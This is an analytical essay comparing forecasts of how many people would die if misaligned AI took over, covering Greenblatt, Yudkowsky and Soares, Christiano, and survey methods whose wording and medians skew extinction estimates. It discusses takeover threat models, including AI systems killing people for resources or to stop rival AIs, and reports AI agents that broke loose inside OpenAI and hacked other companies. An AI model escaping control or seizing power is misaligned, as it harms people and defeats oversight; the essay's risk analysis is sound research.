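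If the three causes are independent, the chance of extinction is 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%, close to his 25%. He estimates that takeovers that don't end in extinction kill about 35% of people on average. The expected share of people killed is therefore 25% + (75% × 35%), or about 51%.

### The argument that nobody would survive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think a misaligned superintelligence would leave no survivors. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025), which they co-wrote, calls human extinction "the expected outcome" of building superintelligence with anything like current methods. It argues that AI ability will not stop at the human level, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be wrong. These premises mostly concern whether a takeover happens. The prediction that nobody would survive one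 depends on a further premise, that superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

Soares defends that premise in *But why would the AI kill us?*. He argues that people take up resources an AI system could use for other things, such as fuelling space probes. People could also build a rival AI, so killing them early would help a system keep its power. One person who replied to the post agreed that a takeover could well kill billions, but put the chance nearer 50% than 99%.

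*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares (as So8res) and Sabien, 2026) reviews the year since their book of the same title came out. It describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents are good reason to raise a takeover forecast, but they are much weaker evidence about deaths after a takeover, because none of the agents was ever in a position to decide whether humanity lived.

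### The cost of sparing humans

Greenblatt thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. AI systems would probably lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach in space. If they kept people only as uploads, they might lose closer to a trillionth.

Critics in the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* questioned whether it matters that sparing humanity would take only a tiny fraction of an AI's resources. If a billionth of the reachable universe is one galaxy, an AI that spared humanity would give up a hundred billion stars. One commenter offered the analogy that someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their budget on apples.

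Greenblatt replied that he meant the kind of concern that would lead an AI system to give up a small share of its resources, however many it had. He argued that humans often care in this way, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. He conceded that AI systems that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not keep humans alive. The two sides could therefore agree completely on what share of resources keeping humans alive would take and still disagree about whether humans would survive.

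### Whether AI systems would care at all

Greenblatt thinks ordinary commercial training could plausibly leave AI systems with a slight preference for respecting what existing people want. One critic called this a very narrow target and argued that developers who could reliably hit it would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

Another commenter accepted Greenblatt's reasoning but put the chance that AI systems would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10% to 15%, including concern that comes from trade. If 15% replaces Greenblatt's 85%, and his 20% chance that a slight motive fails stays the same, AI systems would spare humanity in only 12% of takeovers.

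An AI system that cared about humans might also do something most people would not want. It could store paused copies of human minds until it met someone willing to pay for them, or redesign people to suit a distorted idea of what is good for them. Greenblatt counts uploads that nobody ever runs as dead, but thinks running them would take so few resources that almost any motive would be enough. Other commenters expected alien buyers to prefer a zoo. Such a future could count as either extinction or disempowerment, depending on the definition of death.

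In one later reply, Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems care enough by themselves at about 35%, and in another he put the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50%. He also raised the chance that industrial expansion kills over half of humanity from 25% to perhaps 35%, and put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%. If that 25% is for expansion alone, it replaces the original 15%, and combining it with the other two causes gives about a 32% chance of extinction.

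### Side effects of growth and the takeover itself

Greenblatt and his critics agree that unrestrained industrial growth would kill everyone. He thinks AI systems could expand at full speed until they had the capacity to build shelters, then pause briefly to move people in before resuming. Leaving the Earth intact and growing mainly in space would cause a longer delay, which he expects to be less than three years and probably less than one.

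AI systems might not accept even a short delay if they strongly preferred immediate results or were racing each other for resources. In a race, a system that paused to build shelters could lose a large share of those resources. An AI system might also have a slight wish to save people but never act on it, as human organizations often fail to do low-priority things that take little effort. Greenblatt includes all these possibilities in the 20% chance that slight motives to save people fail.

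Several critics thought the takeover itself was more dangerous than Greenblatt did. They argued that a system only a little smarter than humanity would be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that a killer virus would remove most of those threats at once. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. The critics had a strong objection to this evidence, which was that people who lead coups want a population to rule, whereas AI systems with enough robots would not need one. Greenblatt's better argument is that AI systems might gain power gradually. Killing people early would then only provoke a stronger response, and by the end the systems would no longer need to kill them.

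Humanity has to survive all three dangers, which favors the pessimists. In Greenblatt's favor, either kindness or payment could be enough to protect people from industrial expansion. A forecast near 100% therefore requires great confidence that neither motive would work, and nobody has enough evidence about the goals of systems that don't yet exist to justify that confidence. The same lack of evidence makes Greenblatt's 25% very uncertain, and he describes the notes as "pretty low-effort".

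In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin praises parts of Greenblatt's approach but expects about 89% of people to die if AI takes over. He thinks some misaligned systems would not measure their losses in galaxies at all. For example, a system might make a discovery in physics that upended its understanding of the world, and then set out to kill everyone even if doing so caused it great harm.

Levin gives 29% to extinction or a tiny remnant living in zoo-like conditions, 8% to superintelligence killing between 1% and 99% of people, and 63% to it killing less than 1%. If every outcome in the first two groups is a takeover, and the second kills about half of humanity on average, the expected share of people killed in a takeover is (29 + 4) ÷ 37, or 89%. He seems to have reached the figure this way, which excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. The 89% also can't be compared directly with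 Greenblatt's 25%, because Levin's 29% combines extinction with a form of disempowerment.

### Multiplying the two forecasts

Commenting on the results of the AI safety leaders' survey in 2026, an Effective Altruism Forum user asked Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris put the probability of an AI takeover in that period at about 35% and said he mostly agreed with Greenblatt's estimates of what would follow. The two work together, so his agreement is not independent support for the 25%.

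Multiplying 35% by 25% gives 8.75%, or roughly 9%, for extinction through a takeover, which leaves about 26% for a takeover that some people survive. The 9% includes extinctions as late as 2336, as long as the takeover happens by 2036. When the same user asked about timing, Greenblatt said he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years, though full extinction might take considerably longer. A ten-year forecast, for extinction by 2036, should therefore be lower than 9%, unless other causes make up the difference.

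Another problem with combining the figures is that Greenblatt's 25% covers takeovers at any date, while Shlegeris's forecast covers the next ten years. Greenblatt thinks weaker AI systems would kill more people because they would find it harder to secure power. If takeovers in the next ten years would involve weaker systems than later ones, the right conditional probability for Shlegeris's forecast could be above 25%.

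Greenblatt says it shouldn't change most people's actions much whether extinction follows 10% or 90% of takeovers, because a takeover would be terrible either way. It makes an enormous difference to the outcome shares:

| Chance of extinction, given takeover | Extinction through takeover | Takeover with survivors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 31.5% | 35% |
| 25% | 8.75% | 26.25% | 35% |
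| 90% | 31.5% | 3.5% | 35% |

### Christiano's breakdown from 2023

The 9% also leaves out extinction without a takeover. Paul Christiano estimated something close to this in April 2023, when he published a set of probabilities to clear up confusion about his views. He gave three main figures:

- 22% for an AI takeover, made up of 15% for takeover by systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those systems later build;
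- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the creation of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, made up of 11% from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as more destructive wars;
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

Adding these gives 88%, which is meaningless because the events overlap. The 11% for deaths from a takeover is part of both the 22% and the 20%, and all of the takeovers and mass deaths are also part of the 46%. Christiano's own sum for the 46% is 22% for takeover, 9% for the additional deaths, and 15% for other ways of ruining the future, such as a permanent dystopia or people "driving ourselves crazy". Separating the overlaps gives five futures that do add up:

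| Future | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover, most humans die | 11% |
| Takeover, most humans survive | 11% |
| No takeover, most humans die | 9% |
| No takeover, most humans survive, future irreversibly worse | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

The second row comes from subtraction, which assumes that the takeovers and the deaths happen in the same period. Christiano said almost all of his takeover probability fell within ten years of powerful AI. Those ten years have no fixed calendar dates, so the figures can't be compared with Shlegeris's forecast for 2036.

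Christiano used "most humans" to mean more than half, so none of the figures is a forecast of extinction. They imply a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people (11 ÷ 22), which is similar to Greenblatt's estimate that a takeover would kill half of humanity on average. Like Greenblatt, Christiano expected survivors mainly because AI systems might care slightly about humans.

He did label the 9% as "additional extinction probability" when he added up the 46%, but admitted in a comment that this was imprecise. Using it for extinction without a takeover, and using Greenblatt's 25% for extinction given takeover, would give

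(22% × 25%) + 9% = 14.5%.

More than half of this total would come from the part of the formula that takeover forecasts leave out. But 9% is probably far too high for that part, since a war that kills most people will usually leave some alive. XPT's superforecasters expected extinction in about 2% of nuclear catastrophes, although XPT's definition of a catastrophe included wars that killed far fewer people.

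Christiano told readers to treat the percentages as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on others. His estimates took into account the work people would do to prevent a takeover. He put the chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 50% if nobody did that work, compared with 15% in the main list.

### What Christiano has said in 2026

His newer statements are more alarming about takeover but less precise about deaths. In September, Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated a risk of 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. The statement is about losing control of AI, but the sentence with the numbers doesn't define the event. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and an interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which produced several more figures:

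| Occasion | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board statement | Risk from loss of control, not defined further | One year; three years | 4%; 15% |
| Lectures | AI takeover, if development goes as fast as possible | Three years | About a coin flip |
| Lectures | A person is dead, enslaved or unable to live normally because of misaligned AI | One year | Maybe 20% |
| Podcast | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |

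The coin flip applies only if companies make no effort to slow down, so it does not contradict the 15%, which takes everything into account. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, gives its period as three years, while Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, gives it as the next year or so. Wilkins also quotes the 20%, a bundled forecast that includes "collateral damage", so a person who was alive and free but couldn't go about life normally would count.

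In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano called the one-year takeover risk "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". September's 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1% in relative terms, since 10% is 2.5 times 4%, while 4% is four times 1%. He may have become more worried in those two months, but the figures alone are weak evidence of it.

According to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026), Christiano told a Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. In Wells's subheading, this became the claim that AI "will probably kill most of us". The claims differ because the most likely cause of death can have a probability below 50%. Cancer, for example, is the leading cause of death in Canada but accounts for only about a quarter of deaths.

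Christiano said that if AI took over, it was "reasonably likely many people would die", either during the transition or soon afterward if humans couldn't keep their environment habitable. Even if people survived, he said, it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty". He gave no new probability that most people, or everyone, would die, so the implied 50% from 2023 is still the closest available estimate of the chance that a takeover would kill most people.

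### Splitting by cause instead

Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett divided the risk differently in a survey that they ran in August 2020 and published in 2021. They invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 responded. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and then say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible:

| Scenario | Outcome in the description |
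|---|---|
| One hostile superintelligence comes to dominate the world | The future contains very little of what we value |
| Many AI systems learn to seek influence and then fail catastrophically | Extinction, or permanent loss of all influence |
| AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure but not what people want | Permanent loss of some influence |
| AI makes a war between humans worse | Existential catastrophe of any kind |
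| People deliberately misuse AI | Existential catastrophe of any kind |

The median answers were between 10% and 12.5% for each scenario and 20% for "other scenarios". Individual answers varied so much that every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Most respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The median total for the three scenarios with misaligned AI systems was 50%.

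None of this reveals how much of the risk is extinction. Partial catastrophe is missing altogether, because respondents had to assume an existential catastrophe.

A split by cause is much more useful when each cause has its own forecast of outcomes, as in Greenblatt's table. Suppose a forecaster gives existential catastrophe a 20% chance, half of it from takeover and half from war, and expects extinction in 25% of the takeover cases and 60% of the war cases. The probability of extinction is then 2.5% + 6% = 8.5%. If a treaty halved the risk from war, the probability of existential catastrophe would fall to 15% and that of extinction to 5.5%, so extinction's share would drop from 43% to 37%.

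## How the wording and layout of a question change the shares

In Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey, the researchers' median probabilities for the five catastrophe scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%. The researchers may have thought the scenarios were about equally likely, or they may have known too little to tell them apart and spread their probability evenly. In the second case, they would have given each scenario a lower probability if the list had contained ten. Psychologists have documented this habit of spreading probability evenly and two related habits, any of which can change extinction's share of a forecast even if the forecasters' views about AI stay the same.

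### Listing the parts of an event

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked one group of people how likely it was that a death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average answer was 58%. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, at 22%, 18% and 33%, which adds up to 73%. Both descriptions cover exactly the same deaths. Tversky and Koehler's explanation, in *Support Theory* (1994), is that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description brings a certain amount of evidence to mind, which they call its support, s. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is then

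P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Suppose "AI catastrophe" has a support of 10 and "no catastrophe" has 90, so a forecaster answers 10%. If a survey instead names extinction, disempowerment and partial catastrophe separately, and these have supports of 4, 5 and 6, the total support for catastrophe rises to 15 and the answer to 14% (15 ÷ 105). Listing good outcomes separately lowers the answer. If doing so raised the support for "no catastrophe" from 90 to 135, the answer would fall back to 10% (15 ÷ 150).

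People may take the mention of cancer as a hint that cancer is common. To test this explanation, Tversky and Koehler asked each person what percentage of couples have a certain number of children, choosing the number based on the last digit of that person's phone number. The choice therefore gave no hint about which numbers were common, but the percentages for the different numbers still added up to more than 100%.

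Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which got 50% on average. The other half were given three more diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" got 69% in total, although they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" did for the first group. Gastroenteritis got 31% from the first group and 16% from the second. If forecasters behave like these doctors, they will give extinction a higher probability when it is the only catastrophe listed than when disempowerment and partial catastrophe are listed too.

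In a second experiment, 52 doctors in Tel Aviv considered a man who had just had a heart attack. Each estimated the probability of one of four prognoses, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The four covered every possibility without overlap, yet the average estimates added up to 164%. A survey that asked three separate groups about one AI outcome each could likewise produce a total far above what any respondent believes.

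The size of the effect is hard to predict, and even its direction can change. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report that the parts added up to more than the whole in some experiments and less in others. Dividing an AI survey's total by a standard factor therefore cannot correct for the effect.

### Answers that drift towards equal shares

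Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that a question's wording can change the probabilities people give even without a list of outcomes. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, while "Will the hottest day next week be Sunday?" suggests seven. On questions of this kind, where people knew almost nothing relevant, 49% of those given the second type of wording answered with exactly the equal share, such as one in seven, compared with 19% of those given the first type.

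The effect persisted when people had some relevant knowledge. In another of their studies, people read part of a recommendation letter for a job candidate and estimated the candidate's chance of success. The median was 40% when the wording suggested two possibilities and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the candidates. The groups had only 32 and 41 people. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the studies with 603 Americans and found a weaker effect in most of the scenarios. They found no consistent support for it in a study where people chose between bets.

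Fox and Robert Clemen called the habit partition dependence, because the answers depend on how the possibilities are divided. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, they suggest people start with equal probabilities for every category and then adjust too little. Across five studies, the bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but top experts in decision analysis still showed it. This is a particular worry for AI forecasts, since nobody has much relevant experience of human extinction.

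### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster believes that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction, a 3% chance of causing permanent disempowerment and a 5% chance of causing a partial catastrophe. The total is 10%, and extinction's share of it is 20%. Suppose also that the forecaster's answers are four parts belief and one part equal split, so that with n categories on offer

answer = 0.8 × belief + 0.2 × (1 ÷ n).

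The numbers are invented, but *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a model of the same form. If the choices are "catastrophe" and "none", the forecaster answers 18% for catastrophe, which is 8% plus 10 points from the equal split. If the choices are extinction, disempowerment, partial catastrophe and none, each gets 5 points from the equal split. The answers are then 6.6%, 7.4%, 9% and 77%, respectively, and the three catastrophes add up to 23%.

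| What the forecaster has to answer | Extinction | All catastrophes | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (underlying belief) | 2% | 10% | 20% |
| Catastrophe or none | – | 18% | – |
| Extinction, other catastrophe or none | 8.3% | 21.3% | 39% |
| Extinction, disempowerment, partial catastrophe or none | 6.6% | 23% | 29% |
| Two separate yes-or-no questions, about catastrophe and extinction | 11.6% | 18% | 64% |

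The total rises from 18% to 23% because three of the four categories are now catastrophes, compared with one of two before. Extinction's share moves towards one-third because extinction is one of the three catastrophes. For someone who believed that extinction made up 60% of the same total, the four categories would lower that share to 43%.

Separate yes-or-no questions distort the shares most, because each answer drifts towards 50%. XPT asked about catastrophe and extinction separately, but its median AI expert gave extinction only 3%. In this model, a yes-or-no answer can't be lower than half the weight on the equal split, so that expert's weight was at most 6%, far below the 20% in the example. Even a weight of 2% would matter, though. The beliefs behind the experts' medians of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction would then be about 11.2% and 2%, and extinction's share would be 18%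 instead of 25%.

The same arithmetic can be applied to ESPAI. In 2023 the mean answer was 16.2% for the general extinction question and 9% for "extremely bad" in the five-category question. The equal share is 50% in the first case and 20% in the second, so a weight of 24% on the equal share would account for the whole gap (7.2 ÷ 30) and imply an underlying belief of 5.5% in both cases. However, in 2022 the means were 15.7% and 14%, which would imply a weight of only 6%. The 2022 groups were small enough that chance could explain some of the difference between the two weights, but there is no obvious reason for the habit to become four times as strong in a year. Layout probably explains only part of the 2023 gap.

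### When more detail makes an event seem likelier

The third habit is the conjunction effect, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. Their best-known example is Linda, a fictional woman who had been a politically active philosophy student. In one group of undergraduates, 85% thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

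In an example closer to AI catastrophe, Tversky and Kahneman asked some people to estimate the chance of a flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The average estimate was 2.2%. Other people estimated the chance of a California earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average was 3.1%. Tversky and Kahneman also asked professional forecasters about a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. The forecasters' estimates were more than three times as high when the question paired the break with a Soviet invasion of Poland.

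This may be why the ESPAI question that specifies loss of control as the cause got higher answers than the general version. It could also distort a comparison between outcomes. If a questionnaire has a paragraph on how an engineered virus spreads and causes extinction, but only names "permanent disempowerment" without describing it, the added detail would favor extinction. Reversing the treatment would favor disempowerment. Either way, the shares would partly reflect how much detail the questionnaire gave about each outcome.

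### Answers in percentages and answers in odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed 912 college graduates for comparison with the XPT participants. In a follow-up, it gave the same sample ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1 in X".

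| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

The medians fell by nearly six orders of magnitude, but the ratio between them hardly changed. AI accounts for 40% of the extinction risk in the first column of figures and 50% in the second. Although these are only ratios of medians, they suggest that a share can stay about the same even when the question format makes the total meaningless, as long as both questions use the same format.

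The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so nobody can tell which one mattered. One reader of the results suggested separating the two by giving some people the rare examples as percentages, such as 0.0003% for death by lightning, and asking others for odds after they read about common events, such as rolling a five on a die.

The lower numbers aren't obviously better either. A median of 1 in 15 million means that a typical respondent thought human extinction this century less likely than a particular baby becoming president. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), frequencies can be clearer than percentages for chances below 1%. But some readers of "1 in X" take a larger X for a larger risk, and think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Respondents who type in X themselves could make the same mistake.

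An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among the XPT participants, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change the estimates by a factor of several hundred.

If the graduates' 5% could turn into one in 15 million, the 5% in ESPAI might also mean something far smaller. Katja Grace argued against this in AI Impacts' FAQ on the survey. She wrote that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels they should enter a whole number, would put 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents answered 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those answers also stood for minuscule chances. If a little reflection exposed the mistake, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable machines should have given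 much lower answers than people who hadn't, but their answers were similar or somewhat higher. Grace added that, as far as she knew, researchers had observed the effect only once.

The point about rounding is strong. In a US poll that Rethink Priorities (2024) describes, the most common answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, so the median would have been the same even if every answer of 1% had meant one in a million. However, some people may first think "possible but very unlikely" and then look for a figure that sounds like it, which could be 5% in percentages and one in a million in odds. Grace's argument about reflection is weaker, because people who find AI frightening are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

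Grace acknowledges that many of the 0% and 1% answers might stand for tiny fractions of a percent, and correctly says that this hardly affects the median or the mean. It can change the shares a lot, however. Suppose someone thinks catastrophe has a 2% chance and extinction a 0.1% chance, but answers 1% for extinction because that is the smallest whole number above zero. Extinction's share of the catastrophe risk then rises from 5% to 50%.

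### Naming extinction and waiting for people to mention it

Some AI researchers object to asking about extinction at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, turned down an invitation to take part in ESPAI after reading the questions. He argued that framing questions this way inherently promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat, Scientific American reported. He also objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

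Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. According to AI Impacts, half of the respondents also got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction.

Dietterich's objection to the assumption that such machines will ever exist applies to the five-category question but not to the extinction question, which doesn't make that assumption. Van Erven's complaint is reasonable, but adding a mechanism to the question could easily raise the answers, as mentioning a California earthquake raised estimates for the flood.

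Researchers can partly test the broader charge that naming extinction raises the probability people give it. Redelmeier and colleagues asked some medical students for the chance that the heart attack patient would survive his hospital stay and others for the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost exactly 100%. They concluded that people overestimate the possibilities a question spells out, but don't overestimate an outcome just because the question asks about it. A survey could likewise ask half its respondents for the chance that AI causes extinction or disempowerment, and the other half for the chance that it causes neither. If the two means added up to much more than 100%, asking about an outcome would be inflating its estimate. A sum of 100% would not rule out inflation of the smaller estimate, because a drift towards 50% would raise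 it and lower the larger one by the same amount.

Another approach is to name nothing and see what people bring up. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, did this in a survey led from University College London. They emailed 99,516 authors of AI-related papers in the summer of 2024, offered no payment, and ended up with 4,260 usable responses. Of these people, 3,718 answered the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by topic, with up to three topics for each answer:

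| Topic | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

About 126 researchers therefore raised existential risk unprompted, and about 37 raised disempowerment. The last three topics would make up only 8.4% of the answers even if nobody mentioned more than one of them. We also can't treat the 3.4 to 1 ratio between the first two counts as the ratio of extinction to disempowerment, because the team's "existential risk" includes any catastrophic or irreversible harm, and its "disempowerment" includes losing a sense of meaning because of automation.

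The two survey teams dispute each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that asking experts for predictions reveals very little about diversity or uncertainty in the field. But ESPAI's published answers show plenty of disagreement, ranging from 0% to 70% even without the most extreme tenth. AI Impacts contrasts its own 15% response rate with 4% for the UCL survey. However, the 15% includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% covers only the responses that the UCL team kept. The fairer comparison is with the 7.6% who started the UCL survey, which is still only half ESPAI's rate.

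The 3.4% is a percentage of people and ESPAI's median of 5% is a probability, so the two are compatible. If every AI researcher gave extinction a 5% chance, anywhere from 0% to 100% of them could still name it as their greatest worry. Someone who names it might also think it has only a one in 10,000 chance.

O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That inference goes too far, since 51% of their respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. But the result lends some support to Dietterich's criticism. If few researchers think of extinction until a survey mentions it, mentioning it can change their answers more.

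### Ways to ask that distort less

A survey can ask each person for the total first and then for the parts, and publish both. The forecaster in the example would give a total of 18% and parts that add up to 23%, so readers could at least see the mismatch. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities that are about equally specific, so a survey that lists three kinds of catastrophe should also list several kinds of good or ordinary future. With three of each, the forecaster's total would fall back to 18%, which is still above the 10% they believe.

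In a comment on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), Vasco Grilo proposed asking about several levels of survival between XPT's two thresholds. He suspected that many forecasters had imagined the loss of 99% to 99.99% of humanity when they answered about extinction, although XPT's definition, a population below 5,000, requires the loss of 99.99994%. Separate levels would correct this misreading, but forecasters would also tend to give each new near-extinction category an equal share of the probability.

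Researchers can measure the drift by randomizing which categories people see. Suppose one random group has two choices and gives a mean of 18% for catastrophe, and another has four and gives 23%. In the model above, the equal split gives catastrophe 50% in the first group and 75% in the second. The weight on the equal split is therefore 5 ÷ 25 = 20%, and the underlying belief is (18% − 10%) ÷ 0.8 = 10%. This takes a large survey. If individual answers varied as much as they did in ESPAI, the 20% estimate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points with two groups of 700. With 29 experts, as in XPT, the estimate would be too imprecise to use. Randomizing would still be necessary if people answered with a range, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found the same bias in lower and upper estimates.

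Stan Pinsent, another commenter on Morris's post, suggested showing respondents what their answers imply and letting them revise those answers. The forecaster who answered two yes-or-no questions would learn that they had given extinction 64% of the total, when they believe its share is 20%, and would probably want to fix that. They could lower the extinction figure or raise the total, so the survey should keep both the original and revised answers.

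With a conditional question, respondents don't have to compare two small numbers. The survey would ask them to suppose that AI has caused a catastrophe and to divide 100% between extinction, disempowerment and partial catastrophe. If the forecaster's true shares are 20%, 30% and 50%, the same drift towards equal shares would produce answers of about 23%, 31% and 47%, which are closer to the true shares than the answers from any of the other layouts. The method works less well for someone who thinks extinction is only 1% of the risk, because the drift would raise their answer to 7.5%.

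Longer chains of conditionals can bias forecasts downward. Grilo guessed that extinction forecasts would be much lower if people built them up from several smaller questions. He may be right, but the lower forecasts would not necessarily reflect better reasoning. Joe Carlsmith warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so extra premises tend to lower the final figure. A forecaster who never goes above 90% would end up at about 35% after ten steps, even if every step were certain.

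## What published medians and means reveal about the shares

Survey reports usually give a median or a mean for each question and leave out the individual answers. A reader who has only the median answer to a bundled question has to work out what it implies about extinction's share.

Let U be one person's probability of "extinction or disempowerment". Alone, it implies only that

0 ≤ P(extinction) ≤ U.

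No one's extinction forecast can exceed their total forecast without contradiction, so a group's median extinction forecast can't exceed its median total, and its mean extinction forecast can't exceed its mean total. ESPAI's general version therefore caps researchers' median extinction forecast at 5% and their mean at 16.2%, but sets no minimum above zero for either.

A second answer from the same person can narrow the range. For any two events A and B, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give the limits known as the Fréchet bounds:

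max(P(A), P(B)) ≤ P(A or B) ≤ min(1, P(A) + P(B)).

The probability of at least one of two events is lowest when one event contains the other, and highest when they overlap as little as possible. If someone gives 4% to extinction and 3% to loss of human control, their total is between 4% and 7%. Assuming independence would give 6.9%, but that makes little sense here because the same AI systems could cause both.

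Forecasts for the bundle and for loss of control also put bounds on extinction. Suppose someone gives 5% to the bundle and 3% to loss of control. If they count worlds where everyone has died as loss of control, extinction could be from 2% to 5%. If they count only worlds with survivors, the two outcomes can't overlap and extinction is exactly 2%.

A forecast of deaths by the same deadline can also help separate the shares. If someone gives a 5% chance of extinction or disempowerment by 2100 and a 1% chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity by then, their probability of extinction can be at most 1%, which leaves at least 4% for disempowerment.

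### Why medians do not add

Subtraction works for one person's answers but can fail for a group's medians. Take three forecasters who treat extinction and disempowerment as separate outcomes:

| | Extinction | Disempowerment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Median | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Mean | 5% | 6.7% | 11.7% |

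The two medians add up to 15%, but the median total is 10%. Subtracting the median for extinction from the median total leaves 5% for disempowerment, half the true median. This happens because the medians come from different people, with forecaster B in the middle on extinction and A in the middle on the total.

Medians add if forecasters who give higher probabilities of extinction never give lower probabilities of disempowerment than the others do. Otherwise, the sum of the medians can be far from the median of the total. Suppose two people give extinction 80% and disempowerment 0%, two others do the reverse, and a fifth gives 0% to both. The median is 0% for each outcome and 80% for the total.

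A 2019 survey of machine learning researchers that Grace and colleagues cite is a milder case. Respondents estimated the long-run effects of highly capable AI, using the same five categories as ESPAI. The medians were 20% for extremely good, 27% for good, 16% for neutral, 10% for bad and 2% for extremely bad. The categories cover every possibility, but the medians add up to only 75%.

The same problem affects XPT's forecasts of survivable disasters. Its AI experts had medians of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, and subtracting one from the other gives 9%. Now imagine 29 experts who answer as follows:

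- 14 give 3% to catastrophe and 3% to extinction;
- 14 give 12% to catastrophe and 12% to extinction;
- one gives 12% to catastrophe and 3% to extinction.

The medians are again 12% and 3%, but 28 of the 29 experts think that any AI catastrophe would kill everyone. The median probability of a survivable disaster is 0%, and the median extinction share is 100% instead of 25%.

The median extinction share could also be far below 25%. If 14 experts gave 12% to catastrophe and 0% to extinction, one gave 12% and 3%, and 14 gave 100% and 3%, the two medians would be the same but the median share would be 3%. Real experts surely didn't answer in either of these ways, but the two published medians alone are compatible with any median share from 3% to 100%, so the 25% is only a rough guess.

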